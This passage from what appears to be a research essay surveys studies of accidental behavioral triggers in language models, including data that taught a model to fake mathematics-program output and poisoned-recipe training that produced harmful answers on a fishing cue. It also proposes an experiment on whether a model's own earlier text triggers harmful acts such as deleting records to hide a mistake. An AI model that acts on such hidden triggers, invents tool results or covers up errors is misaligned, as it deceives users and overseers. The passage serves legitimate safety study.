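Models pick up other triggers by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found many in current assistants. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5+8=13.

They traced some of these habits to the training data of Tülu 3, an open model. The model tended to respond with code when a request used formal words, because such words were concentrated in its coding data. For example, "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding collection. About 250 examples that corrected false claims about inventors also taught the model to reject true ones. Adding examples with true claims reduced the problem.

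Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove such associations. Tülu 3 had learned to write as if it were using a mathematics program when a problem contained LaTeX, a notation for formulas. It had no access to the program and made up the results. Adding LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning made this behavior 50% more common. The behavior persisted through reinforcement learning on mathematics, in which the model trained on its own answers.

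Authorship could become a cue in the same way. Developers often collect examples of refusals, code and conversation from different models, so each behavior may appear in a different model's style. But Murray and colleagues searched only single replies to single requests, so they wouldn't have found a trigger in a model's own earlier turns.

The harmful triggers that Dubiński and colleagues studied also came from accidental associations. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes that contained poison. The model gave no harmful answers to their standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

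Training on text that is less like a model's own may create stronger triggers. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to answer trivia questions wrongly, with prompts that told it to do so. When the same instruction was added to unrelated questions, 11.6% of replies were harmful if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if Qwen3-32B had. In a related test on two other models, the effect grew with the surprisal of the training text. But the trigger was still the instruction, and training on a model's own text didn't weaken the effect in every model.

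One of their datasets may have accidentally linked behavior to authorship. They diluted examples of insecure code, which GPT-4.1 hadn't written, with harmless replies that GPT-4.1 had generated. Training GPT-4.1 on this mixture therefore paired its own style with good behavior and another style with bad behavior. They found that a coding format brought out harmful answers, but they didn't test whether another author's style would too. If it did, the model would behave worse after text by others, which is the opposite of the feared effect.

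There appears to be no documented case in which switching between human-written and sampled text, with the same content and speaker label, changed whether a model refused or acted harmfully. This is weak evidence that no such trigger exists, because hardly anyone has made the comparison.

### An experiment on authorship alone

A decisive experiment would give a model the same request and the same events so far, but vary who wrote the assistant's earlier turns. For each request, researchers would need four versions of the history:

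- the model's own sample, written in that context
- a version with the same content by a person
- a version with the same content by another model
- a paraphrase of the model's sample by a separate program

All four versions should be in the assistant's turn, with the same length and formatting. Researchers should also convert each version to plain text and retokenize it, because sampled text can split words into tokens in unusual ways. People who don't know who wrote each version should check that they all describe the same actions, including any mistakes or broken rules.

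The versions should have similar average surprisal for the model under test. But surprisal is part of the signature, so matching it could remove the trigger. Researchers therefore need both matched and unmatched sets. If a difference appears only in the unmatched set, the model is probably reacting to how predictable the text is.

The model would then continue the task without being asked about authorship. Researchers would count how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it takes harmful actions in a simulated workplace, such as deleting records to hide a mistake. Some histories should be innocent and others should include minor misconduct, since a trigger might affect the model's behavior only when there is misconduct to continue.

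Two models, A and B, should read each other's text as well as their own. Let r(A, B) be the rate at which A acts harmfully after text by B. The effect of a model's own authorship is then

[r(A, A) − r(A, B)] − [r(B, A) − r(B, B)]

The two differences add up if each model behaves worse after reading its own text, but they cancel if B's text makes every model that reads it behave worse.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
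|---|---|
| Each model changes only after its own text, even with matched surprisal | A trigger tied to the model's own signature |
| The model changes after any AI's text but not after human text | A reaction to AI style, as the prediction route suggests |
| The difference disappears with matched surprisal | A reaction to predictable text |
| The paraphrase has the same effect as the original | A reaction to content, organization or general AI style |
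| All versions have the same effect | No trigger large enough to detect in the tested behaviors |

Detecting a difference in how often a rare behavior occurs takes very large samples. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, telling a rate of 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 trials per version. Telling 10 cases per 100,000 from 20 takes about 235,000 trials per version. Only a developer is likely to have that many realistic conversations, and people would struggle to write that many matching histories.

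A null result would mean more if the same method could find a known trigger. Researchers could plant one by training a copy of the model to do something harmless after its own text, such as ending its response with a particular word, and then run the experiment on the copy. This would show how strong a natural trigger would have to be for the experiment to detect it.

Running the experiment on Olmo 3 after each stage of training would also test the deployment route. If a lack of feedback on its own text causes the difference, the difference should be largest after supervised fine-tuning or preference training and shrink during reinforcement learning. If it grew instead, reinforcement learning would have taught the model to treat its own text differently, even though this stage was supposed to make that text ordinary.
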